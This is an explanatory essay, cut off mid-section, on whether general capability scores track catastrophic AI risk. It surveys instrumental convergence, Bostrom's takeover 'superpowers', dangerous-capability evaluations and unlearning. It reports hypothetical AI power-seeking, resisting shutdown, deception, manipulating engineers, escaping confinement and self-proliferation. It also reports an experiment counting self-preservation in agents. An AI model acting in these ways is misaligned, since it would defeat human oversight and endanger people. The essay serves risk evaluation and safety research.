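# Is general capability itself the thing to measure when assessing catastrophic AI risk? The argument from instrumental convergence

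## The argument and the terms it uses

Before a company releases a new AI model, someone has to judge how much harm it could do. Developers who follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice assess four dangers every time, and must run tests aimed at each one, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Developers usually also measure how well a new model does overall on questions and tasks from many fields. Relying on that overall score would take less work, so an evaluator could reasonably wonder whether it is enough.

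The argument for measuring general capability starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. If the skills that serve those intermediate goals would also enable a catastrophe, a test of general capability is also a test of danger. Critics reply that danger comes from a few particular skills, what a system can access, and how it tends to behave. Some of this disagreement is only about the meaning of words like "capable", so it helps to define them before weighing the arguments.

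### Instrumental convergence

A convergent subgoal is an intermediate goal that is useful for most final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone cares about a tax return for its own sake, but a violinist saving for a better instrument and a dentist hoping to retire early both fill one in, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of either plan. Someone who knew nothing about their aims could still predict that they would fill one in.

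The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already made the argument for machines. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI system to model its own workings and improve them. It would make its goals explicit as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is) and act increasingly like the rational agent of economics textbooks. It would guard its utility function against changes and its measure of success against corruption. It would also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant only that they appear unless designers counteract them.

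Omohundro's favourite illustration is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. An unplugged robot can't win, so the goal gives it a reason to avoid being unplugged and no reason not to hurt the person who tries to unplug it. More resources would also help it win. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added money, which the robot could use to buy chess books and hire tutors, and reasoned that wanting money could lead it to rob banks. By then he had sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

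Bostrom's list has five entries and overlaps heavily with Omohundro's:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that is still around later can still work for its goal.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent whose final goals change will stop working for the present ones, so it has reason to prevent the change.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
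- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project.

He hedged most of these. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and for an agent without easy ways to gather and convert resources, gathering more may not be worth the effort. How useful these goals are also depends on whether the agent has rivals of similar strength. He was writing mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence, because he thought a more intelligent agent was more likely to recognize what would help it achieve its goals.

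Bostrom's wording of the thesis jumps from the claim that certain intermediate goals would *help* many agents to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to *pursue* them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes these claims and points out that arguments about AI catastrophe need a stronger one, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the leading defences of the thesis, including the mathematical power-seeking theorems, fail to establish the strong claim.

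How much this weakens the argument depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. Catastrophic potential is the largest-scale harm a system could cause or enable if someone misused it or its own aims went wrong. To estimate it, an evaluator assumes a bad aim, whether from a criminal or from faulty training, and works out how far the system would get. Thorstad's bank robbery example is about how likely the bad aim is, so it matters a lot for forecasts of catastrophe and much less for estimates of potential.

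### One system, four properties

Take an imaginary model that a software company uses to maintain its programs.

An AI system's *general capability* is how well it performs across a wide range of tasks. For example, one system might write good code, pass law exams, plan projects, explain chemistry and draft persuasive letters. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the term "artificial general intelligence" for a system at the far end of this scale, one that applies reasoning, memory and planning at or above human level to a wide range of work, from writing software to running a company.

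A *dangerous capability* is a specific skill that could directly contribute to large-scale harm. The maintenance model would have one if it could find an unknown flaw in widely used server software and write a program that exploits it. Another model with the same overall results might lack that skill, for instance because its developers kept material about such attacks out of the training data. A model that refuses every request for an attack may still have the skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this account, refusals don't show whether a model has the skill.

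An *affordance* is anything the system has to act with, such as tools, internet access, a computing budget, permissions or human helpers. The company has given its model a command line, an internet connection, passwords for the test servers and an engineer who runs whatever the model recommends. If the company put the same model behind a chat window with no tools, the model would be just as skilled at finding flaws, but it could affect the world only through the people who read its answers. In Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), affordances determine which of its capabilities a system can exercise at a given time. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later report from the same organisation, separates tools from the permission to use them. Here "affordance" covers both, since the company can change either overnight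 without changing the model.

*Propensity* is how a system tends to behave when it could behave otherwise. Suppose the maintenance model has a repair to finish but lacks permission for it, and can read a file containing an administrator's password. It can stop and ask or use the password, and exam results can't establish which it will do.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability from propensity by how each is tested. Both are dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass, because they concern what would happen under given conditions. A tester measures a capability by varying the difficulty of the task and recording where success falls off, and a propensity by varying the incentives. To test the maintenance model's capability, the tester would give it increasingly obscure flaws to find. To test its propensity, the tester would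 keep the repair the same and vary the deadline, the clarity of the rule about passwords, or whether anyone seems to be watching.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran an experiment much like the password case. They gave AI agents realistic, low-stakes jobs at a command line, in eight variants that differed in features such as monitoring, the clarity of the instructions and whether an honest route to the goal was open. After adjustment, they counted behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, such as self-preservation, in 86 of 1,680 samples (5.1%). If Voudouris and colleagues are right, this rate is not a fixed property of the models, because it would change with a different mix of incentives. The experiment does show that researchers can measure propensity separately from skill. CSET notes that the European code already requires developers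 to examine a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities.

### The argument in four steps

With the terms fixed, the argument for relying on a general measure goes like this:

1. The same few subgoals serve almost any final goal.
2. Skill at reaching those subgoals is much of what broad competence consists of.
3. A catastrophe would require the same skill.
4. A general measure of competence therefore tracks catastrophic potential.

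The first step requires only the weak claim that the subgoals are useful, which Thorstad doesn't set out to refute. This step covers misuse as well as runaway machines, because a terrorist's aim is one of the many final goals that require money, information and freedom from interference.

The step from subgoals to competence looks almost true by definition if intelligence is what Bostrom takes it to be, roughly a general skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent that is good at finding means to ends will be good at finding the means that serve most ends. But companies measure results on particular tests, not intelligence in that sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could bring down civilisation, warns that a strong result on a reasoning task doesn't establish reliable planning, tool use or execution. The argument relies most on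 those parts of competence.

Most routes to very large harm seem to require these skills, because someone or something has to keep a plan going for a long time, obtain equipment or access, win people's cooperation and avoid being stopped. Ngo and colleagues go further and regard releasing a power-seeking general intelligence as an unacceptable risk even if nobody can specify how it would gain power, because they expect highly intelligent agents to be very effective at achieving their goals. The main attraction of a general measure is that it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right list of disasters.

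However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that not every harmful outcome requires broad excellence, because a narrow skill can matter a great deal when it works through a powerful interface. A program that can only balance the load on an electricity grid, for example, could black out a region.

The conclusion then moves from competence to a *measure* of competence, which in practice is a general score, a single number that summarises results on many tests. Two models can both score 70 out of 100, one because it loses track of long plans and the other because it is bad at poetry, but only the first weakness would hold back a catastrophe. Voudouris and colleagues argue more generally that an average mixes different sources of difficulty and conceals why a system fails. Whoever builds the score also has to decide how much each task counts. One proposal, simplicity weighting, is to average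 performance over all tasks but give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A game with a few short rules would then count for more than a job that takes a thick manual to specify. Universal intelligence, a theoretical measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, works on this principle.

### Three meanings of "tracks"

Even someone who grants every step so far can be unsure what has been shown, because "tracks" could mean any of these:

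- A low score rules danger out.
- A higher score means more danger.
- A given score is enough for danger.

These can easily differ. The table covers three invented worlds, each with thirty models, of which ten have low general scores, ten have middling scores and ten have high scores. It gives the number of dangerous models in each group, where a model counts as dangerous if its catastrophic potential passes an agreed line.

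| World | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores | The only meaning that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | A low score rules danger out |
| B | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | A higher score means more danger |
| C | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | A given score is enough for danger |

Each of these worlds is plausible. In world A, weak models can't carry out any serious plan, and developers have removed hazardous knowledge from most of the strongest models. World B has a simple correlation with exceptions at both ends. In world C, half of the low scorers are specialised laboratory tools that can do one hazardous thing very well, and the high scorers are capable enough to work out any skill they lack.

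World B depends on reading "more danger" loosely, as a rising share. If a model with a higher score always had greater catastrophic potential than a model with a lower one, and some models were dangerous while others weren't, then a single score would separate the harmless models from the dangerous ones, and the three meanings would be true together. People who talk as if a general score settles everything are often assuming something close to this. Data on real models could at best show a strong correlation, which wouldn't justify that assumption.

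The difference matters because evaluators use scores for different purposes. Skipping the specialised tests on weak models is safe only if low scores rule out danger, and a single laboratory tool of the kind in world C would make that policy a mistake. Testing the highest scorers first requires only that danger generally rises with the score, so a few exceptions matter little. Restricting every model above some score, whatever the other tests find, assumes that a high score alone is enough to establish danger.

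The four steps support these uses unevenly. If a catastrophe requires broad competence, then systems without it are safe, but the grid program is a direct counterexample. The steps don't establish that competence is *sufficient* for catastrophe. A defender has to add that competence makes up for whatever else is missing. Instrumental convergence offers a way to argue this, because gaining resources and access is itself a convergent subgoal, so an able enough system with a bad aim could try to obtain the affordances it lacked at the start. How well that works depends on what the system starts with. The maintenance model has passwords, a network and a trusting engineer, but on an offline machine with one cautious user it would have very little to work with, however well it planned.

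## The case that general competence is itself the danger

People who hold this view think that being broadly competent and being good at gaining power are largely the same thing. One of the most direct arguments for it is *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022), a short post on the online forum LessWrong. In it, tailcalled asks why one mind can be good at many different things. The answer is meant to support the second of the four steps, that skill at reaching convergent subgoals makes up much of broad competence.

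### Why general ability exists

The puzzle comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that every method of solving problems does equally well when its results are averaged over all possible problems. tailcalled illustrates this with a test made up of questions like 2 + 2 and 3 × 2. If the test has ten questions, a program that answers them all correctly gets ten points, and a program that leaves the page blank gets none. But the set of all conceivable tests also includes one that deducts a point for every correct answer. On that test the first program gets minus ten and the second still gets zero, so both programs average zero over the two tests.

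*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact version. Any program that learns to sort things into two classes has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples across all possible problems.

For example, a spam filter has studied some labelled emails and must now label three new ones. The true labels could turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. If all eight are equally likely, then whatever the filter guesses, it gets all three right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases, and none right in one case. That makes 12 correct labels out of 24, or half. The emails it studied don't help, because they don't make any of the eight outcomes more likely than the others.

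In the real world the continuations are not equally likely. Hardly anyone meets a test that penalizes correct arithmetic. If such a test turned up once in a hundred times, the program that does sums would average 9.8 points and the blank page would still average zero. This leads tailcalled to conclude that general ability exists only because real problems have parts in common, so a method for handling one of those parts is useful in many problems. If every goal needed its own method, nothing would count as "general intelligence".

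The post explains progress in AI research in the same way. Researchers find methods that work on problems that keep coming up. Image-recognition networks are widely useful because of how light behaves, and training on huge amounts of internet text works because the text reflects so much of the world. On this view, intelligence may be a large collection of tricks with no simple core, and researchers would still reach general intelligence by adding more tricks.

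Some critics use the same theorems to argue that general intelligence is a confused idea. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that no system with finite resources can be good at everything computable, and that humans feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, plays badly compared with chess software.

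The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already made the point on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it will meet.

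That concession does not weaken the argument about danger, which requires only that a system be good at the problems that arise in this world, including making money, writing software and persuading people. Such a system could be hopeless at almost every computable task and still be a threat.

Goldfeder and colleagues' second, stronger argument is that, with a fixed budget, a system that concentrates on one task can usually do better at it than a system that must also cover unrelated tasks. If so, the best system for some hazardous task might have an unimpressive general score. That is a problem for the fourth step, which goes from competence to a general measure of danger.

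### Zoellner's objection: simplicity

In the comments under tailcalled's post, Logan Zoellner explained general ability differently. Zoellner argued that the no-free-lunch theorems apply only to a completely disordered world. Our world is orderly and simple explanations tend to be right, so a system that prefers them will do well at many kinds of tasks. According to Zoellner, this preference is at the root of intelligence, rather than instrumental convergence.

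Zoellner gives the example of a program that has to be good at both factoring large numbers and playing Go, while running on an idealised computer. The two tasks share no subgoals, and the program can't acquire real-world resources. A program that favours simple hypotheses would still do better than one that searched blindly through every possible method.

tailcalled answered that a world in complete disorder is mostly just a world without common tasks. Go programs work because different games of Go have a lot in common. They all start from the same empty grid, and certain patterns of stones come up again and again. None of this is any use for factoring, so the shared-subtasks view predicts that people will use quite different algorithms for the two problems, and they do. The one subgoal the two tasks do share is having plenty of computing power, and people use computers for both. tailcalled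 also thought that a program which first worked out which of the two tasks it faced, and then ran the right method, would beat Zoellner's general learner.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) supports Zoellner's premise. It calls the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems misguided for any real situation, and points out that learning from experience provably works if the world has structure and the learner picks the simplest theory that fits.

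Goldblum and colleagues tested this on real data. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Random data almost never has a short program, because at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets compress far better than random data. The researchers also rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks learned from them even though the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph.

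Recognising a cat and predicting a late flight share no obvious subtask, unless "subtask" is meant very broadly. tailcalled's post does use the word broadly, and counts even matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, as instrumentally convergent. But if any reusable piece of computation is a shared subtask, gaining power is only one of a great many, and a system could be good at most of them but poor at gaining power.

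So Zoellner's objection weakens the second step but not the first, since money and access are useful whatever the reason for general ability. The objection is also less reassuring than it seems, because a learner that can pick up any sufficiently regular skill could also learn to gain power, given the data and the practice. An evaluator who accepted Zoellner's account would need to worry about what a system could learn as well as what it can already do.

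### Why the useful and the dangerous might be inseparable

Tailcalled argues that instrumental convergence is a special case of shared subtasks, because many strategies involve gaining or keeping power (which includes resources). A very generally capable system will therefore be good at that step. The post offers no proof of this, unlike the power-seeking theorems that Thorstad criticises.

The word "power" can mislead because it brings coups and conquest to mind. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, preferred "optionality-seeking", since much of the behavior the argument covers is just keeping options open. For example, spending money on seeing friends leads to more invitations, more help in a crisis and more job leads, but it wouldn't normally be called seeking power.

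The same shared subtasks make AI worth paying for. A program that classifies photographs is a useful product only if it works on more than one particular photograph. An AI that could earn money on its own would be more useful still. There may even be demand for manipulation, as tailcalled bets that the Chinese police would like an AI that could break up dissidents' social networks. Developers therefore want systems that are good at convergent subgoals, and the hard part is directing that ability.

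The commenter leogao concluded that artificial general intelligence "is dangerous for exactly the same reason why it is useful". On this view, the same kind of thinking produces both the wanted and the unwanted results, so there is no single faulty component that engineers could find and remove. leogao allowed that developers might avoid the problem by relying on less general systems, which can be surprisingly effective, but wouldn't count on it.

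If leogao is right, an evaluator has some reason to trust a general measure, since there is no separate dangerous ability that the measure would miss. But this inference is more convincing for planning and persuasion than for specialised knowledge, because a company can sell a good coding assistant that has no knowledge of nerve agents.

Erik Jenner agreed with most of the post but objected that useful work requires *some* power-seeking, not an unlimited amount. An AI assigned to build working nanotechnology, for example, would need laboratory equipment, materials and computing time. Killing everyone who might interfere would make it slightly more likely to succeed, but the people who wanted the nanotechnology wouldn't need the AI to do that, and they would be happy for it to let itself be switched off. Jenner proposed working both on giving more powerful systems the right goals and on finding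 ways to do the same jobs with systems that seek less power.

tailcalled didn't entirely disagree, but thought "limit power-seeking" a poor guide for research, because it describes only what to avoid, and what it describes is often something people want. Researchers should work out which kinds of power-seeking are the problem. An AI that accepts correction doesn't have to be weak, either. It could build up a great deal of infrastructure and simply never use it against the people in charge.

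Jenner's point can be about behaviour or about ability. If the AI is able to remove everyone in its way but is disposed not to, all four steps still hold, because an estimate of catastrophic potential already assumes a bad aim. tailcalled's well-equipped but obedient AI is an example, and its catastrophic potential is enormous. If the AI does the job without ever being able to overpower anyone, Jenner's objection applies to the third step. The useful skill and the catastrophic skill might be the same in kind but differ greatly in amount, and an evaluator would need to know by how much.

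### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

In chapter 6 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes what an AI would have to be good at to take over the world. He calls these abilities cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists six:

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
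| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people's decisions, talking its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure, or breaking out of confinement |
| Technology research | Building weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on influence and equipment |

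An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. Several of the six superpowers correspond closely to Bostrom's convergent subgoals. Intelligence amplification is skill at cognitive enhancement, technology research is skill at technological perfection, and hacking and economic productivity are both ways of acquiring resources. This connects the first and third steps of the argument, because the abilities that would serve almost any goal are also the ones a takeover would require.

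Intelligence amplification differs from the other skills on the list because an AI that had it could build whatever else it lacked. It consists mostly of skill at AI research and programming, so an AI that was bad with people, for example, could design and train a component that was good with them. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do now, from its indirect reach, which is what it could eventually do by first developing new abilities. Enough skill at intelligence amplification puts every other intellectual skill within indirect reach.

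How fast this would go depends on how hard each further improvement is. Bostrom writes the relationship as

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose the AI does all the work itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then *I* grows at the rate *I*/*k*, which is exponential growth. With *k* at one year, intelligence doubles about every eight months. But suppose recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that it equals *kI*. The two *I*s cancel, and the AI gains the same fixed amount every year however clever it gets.

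The formula alone doesn't show which case is realistic. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of return on reinvested intelligence the key issue. A slow rate wouldn't refute the claim about indirect reach, but it would give people much longer to notice and respond.

An AI might also be able to use other superpowers to become more capable. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI with extraordinary social skills could get human researchers to improve it. An AI with ordinary social skills and a lot of money, which it could get through business or hacking, could probably do the same.

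Bostrom also doubts that an AI could easily have only one superpower. To excel at engineering, it might also need to understand vague requests, predict how a design would behave outside the laboratory, handle unexpected faults and obtain materials. An AI that could do all this would have a fairly broad set of abilities. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI that excels at molecular design and little else, if the technology it invented were powerful enough.

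Bostrom expects intelligence to bring so much power partly because humans, with somewhat better mental faculties than other apes, have come to dominate the planet. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares a future AI's advantage over humans to a human's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant's advantage over a mouse might be a closer comparison. Another possible objection, raised as a question in the reading group, is that human success came from better ways of storing and passing on knowledge, in which case a fairly specific improvement made the difference.

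Davis's objection bears on the fourth step. Potential for catastrophe could stay nearly flat while competence rises a long way, and then increase sharply. Before that increase, a higher competence score would be very weak evidence of greater danger.

Bostrom didn't want to rely on a general score. He says that if we learned some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving intelligence tests. He listed superpowers because he thought it more informative to ask whether a system could succeed at particular strategically important tasks. So Bostrom, one of the best-known sources for the view that general competence is dangerous, accepts something like the first three steps and is sceptical of the fourth.

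### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence helps to explain why breadth in particular should be dangerous. He defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation.

*Optimisation* here means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in the system's preferences. *Cross-domain* means doing so in many different settings, including unfamiliar ones. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who watches them both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. *Efficient* means doing so without enormous resources. Evolution produced both bees and beavers, but it was very inefficient because it took vast numbers of real-life trials.

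Breadth of competence matters because people will try to stop a dangerous AI, and they can usually stop a narrow opponent by doing something outside its domain. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If any means of winning had been allowed, Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have responded because it had no model of anything outside the board. A tiger will chase someone who runs and wait under the tree for someone who climbs, but it has no defense against poisoned meat. An AI that was competent in every domain its opponents might use would be far harder to stop this way.

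A defender can use this to respond to the example of the program that can only balance the load on an electricity grid. Once engineers realised what was happening, they could disconnect the program, and it wouldn't copy itself to another computer or persuade them to leave it running. But the region would already have lost its power. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for a catastrophe that takes months and meets resistance, and weak for one that is over before anybody can react.

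The definition also makes it hard to measure danger by intelligence alone. Because Yudkowsky divides a system's achievements by the resources it uses, a less intelligent system with vast resources can affect the world more than a highly intelligent one with almost none. He accepts this, and says that optimisation power, which omits the division, is a better measure of raw impact. He adds that if two equally intelligent opponents have different resources, the one with more will usually win. Catastrophic potential is a matter of raw impact, so even on Yudkowsky's account an evaluator would need to know what resources a system has, although a very intelligent system would need fewer.

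### Why a list of forbidden skills never closes

These ideas combine into what could be called the substitution argument. Suppose a developer draws up a list of dangerous skills and makes sure that its model has none of them. If the model is broadly able, it has at least three ways to make up for a missing skill:

- **Learn it.** The model could study public material and practise.
- **Buy it.** It could hire a specialist, or pay for a program that does the job.
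- **Work around it.** It could choose a plan that doesn't need the skill.

If the developer of the imaginary maintenance model removed its ability to exploit flaws in server software, the model could still get into a server in other ways. It could read published reports about similar flaws until it understood them, pay a contractor who didn't ask many questions, or persuade the trusting engineer to hand over a password. The developer could add persuasion to the list of abilities to remove, but would then have to consider forged documents and bribery. Each addition closes one route but leaves the model's general ability to find others. The developer can't add that ability to the list because, as leogao pointed out, it is also what makes the model worth having.

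The AI researcher Kaj Sotala gives another reason to expect such lists to be incomplete. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he discusses "crucial capabilities", those that would be enough for an AI to do enormous damage. He focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but says he has no comprehensive list and expects that many combinations of abilities, some still unknown, could be just as dangerous as superintelligence.

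The argument does not justify its step from "could obtain the skill" to "as good as has it". *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, tailcalled's follow-up to the original post, argues that some process has to put the solution to a task into an AI. In ordinary software, a programmer does this by hand. A model that wants to teach itself to break into servers needs something like training material, a safe place to practise and a way of telling whether an attempt worked. Hiring a contractor takes money and creates a witness. Working around a missing skill may mean settling for a slower or less reliable plan. Removing a skill is therefore useful even if no list of dangerous skills is ever complete, because working around the gap takes the model time and gives other people a chance to notice.

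How much the developer gains depends on the skill. Following a published recipe takes little practice, but some laboratory techniques take a long time to learn at the bench, and a model without a laboratory can't learn them that way. The substitution argument is most convincing for skills that consist of reasoning and information, and for systems that already have money, tools and time.

It also implies that an evaluator should measure how quickly a system learns something new. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea of general intelligence, but they recommend much the same thing for different reasons. They want the field to judge AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks and the range of tasks it can learn. A general score built from exam results mostly measures what a system can already do. Two models could get the same score even if one can master an unfamiliar tool in a day and the other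 never can, and the substitution argument applies much more strongly to the first.

Sotala's idea of crucial capabilities also counts against relying on generality. He imagines an AI that has only the abilities needed to take over the world and is mediocre or worse at everything else. It wouldn't count as a superintelligence in the usual sense, so people watching for one might overlook it. It would also score poorly on any test that averaged over a wide range of tasks. This affects the third step as well as the fourth, because a catastrophe might require a handful of abilities at a high level and very little else. The level required depends partly on the rest of the world. Sotala points out that how skilled an AI must be at biological attack to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are, which no test of the AI alone can measure.

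## The case that a few specific skills are the danger

An evaluator who thinks an AI like Sotala's is possible will want to test directly for the few skills it would need. This view holds only if a few skills are enough to cause very large harm and can rise or fall separately from a model's other abilities. Researchers have tested the second condition by removing hazardous knowledge from models and checking what else the models lost.

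### A list of nine skills

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is the founding statement of this approach. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The paper covers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption as severe as a war between states. It says developers should find out whether a model could cause such harm and, separately, whether it is inclined to. To help answer the first question, it lists nine dangerous capabilities and describes the list as incomplete.

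| Capability | Part of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them |
| Deception | Telling believable lies and keeping track of what to conceal |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Getting people to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Political strategy | Gaining influence where many actors compete for it |
| Weapons acquisition | Getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones |
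| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Building new AI systems or improving existing ones |
| Situational awareness | Telling whether it is in training, under test or in use |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping from its own computer, earning money and running other AI systems |

Under the paper's rule, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its "capability profile" would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it were misused or had bad aims. The profile records the model's level in each skill, and a model can meet the rule without having all nine. Shevlane and colleagues expect the worst scenarios to combine several skills, but they point out that a user can sometimes supply a missing one, or get it from hired workers or another AI system.

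They left out many skills that are useful for almost everything, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although they accepted that these could matter too. This shortens the list, but the rule is hard to apply consistently. Long-horizon planning is on the list, even though the paper describes it as working across many domains and carrying over to unfamiliar settings. That is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence, and any company that sells AI agents wants its product to have it. All six of Bostrom's superpowers are also on the list in some form. Hacking appears as cyber-offence, for example, and intelligence amplification as AI development.

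People who emphasise general competence and people who emphasise specific skills largely agree about which abilities matter, but disagree about whether one number can represent them all. Shevlane and colleagues concede that results on dangerous capabilities will often correlate with a model's overall ability. They consider this correlation a hazard, because a company that saw a rival's results could learn that it was falling behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. They also expect the most capable models to be especially risky, because these models can do more kinds of task and extreme harm is so difficult to cause that even well-funded terrorist groups often fail.

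A correlation wouldn't make the separate tests redundant. One early test the paper describes is a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to steer a conversation until its human partner, who doesn't know about the game, says a particular word. A developer who knew only the model's scores in law and chemistry would have to guess how well it played.

### Danger without generality

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the focus on artificial general intelligence distracts people from nearer threats. An AI would only need strong biological abilities to help an expert develop a new biological weapon, and large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. AI has so far improved unevenly, and if that continues, the first systems to endanger whole societies will probably be superhuman in one hazardous area and mediocre elsewhere.

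In the biological example, however, a human expert chooses the aim, obtains equipment, keeps the project secret and deals with whatever goes wrong. The expert therefore provides the broad competence that a catastrophe requires. An evaluator who tests only the AI won't measure the expert's contribution, and could wrongly conclude from a low general score that the AI is harmless.

A narrow system acting on its own would have nobody to do those things for it. Transformer accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on general intelligence. The argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for an AI that pursues its own aims against resistance, where Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue and the kicked table applies.

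A similar objection applies to "human-level AI", which many people treat as the point where the danger starts. Human level is a proxy for several thresholds that matter more, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to overpower people who try to intervene. The proxy gets worse as AI approaches those thresholds. From a hundred miles away, the distance to London is a good estimate of the distance to any address in London, but at the edge of the city it is nearly useless. A rough comparison with humans was good enough when AI was far from every threshold, but it can't show which one a system will cross first.

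Games provide some evidence for this. When chess computers first beat the best human players, the humans probably still had better intuition about positions, but the computers more than made up for it by searching through possible moves. Go programs that could beat the world's best players had a blind spot that let much weaker players defeat them. Someone who knew about the blind spot beforehand might have wrongly concluded that the programs couldn't yet beat a champion. An AI's failure at a task is reassuring only if a dangerous system would have to be able to do that task.

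This is also a reason to talk about "capabilities" rather than "intelligence" when discussing catastrophe. People disagree about what intelligence is, and some connect it with consciousness or true understanding. A system could write a working cyberattack without either. But the word "capabilities" can suggest that someone chooses each skill separately, and readers may then wonder why anyone would choose to give a system the ability to deceive.

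If developers reward a system for results and leave the method open, it may learn to deceive without being asked to, because deception helps with many goals. A chess program trained only to win can learn to feint. A language model good enough to predict how people will react to a true statement can probably also predict how they'll react to a false one. Instrumental convergence would then shape which skills a system acquires during training, and developers who wanted only a broadly useful system would find some of the nine capabilities improving along with its other skills.

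### Removing knowledge after training

If hazardous skills were just general ability applied to a bad purpose, removing one would make the model worse at everything. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove hazardous knowledge without causing that wider loss. To measure this knowledge, they wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

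The questions cover knowledge related to or leading up to dangerous information, and leave out the most sensitive material. To check that this was a fair substitute, the researchers tested models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The models did about as well on these as on the public biology questions. Li and colleagues regard a low WMDP score as more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

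They then developed a form of "unlearning", which means further training that removes something a model has already learned. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations for a prompt telling the model that it was a novice in a hazardous subject with those for a prompt telling it that it was an expert. The difference gave them a direction from expert to novice. They trained the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

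total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

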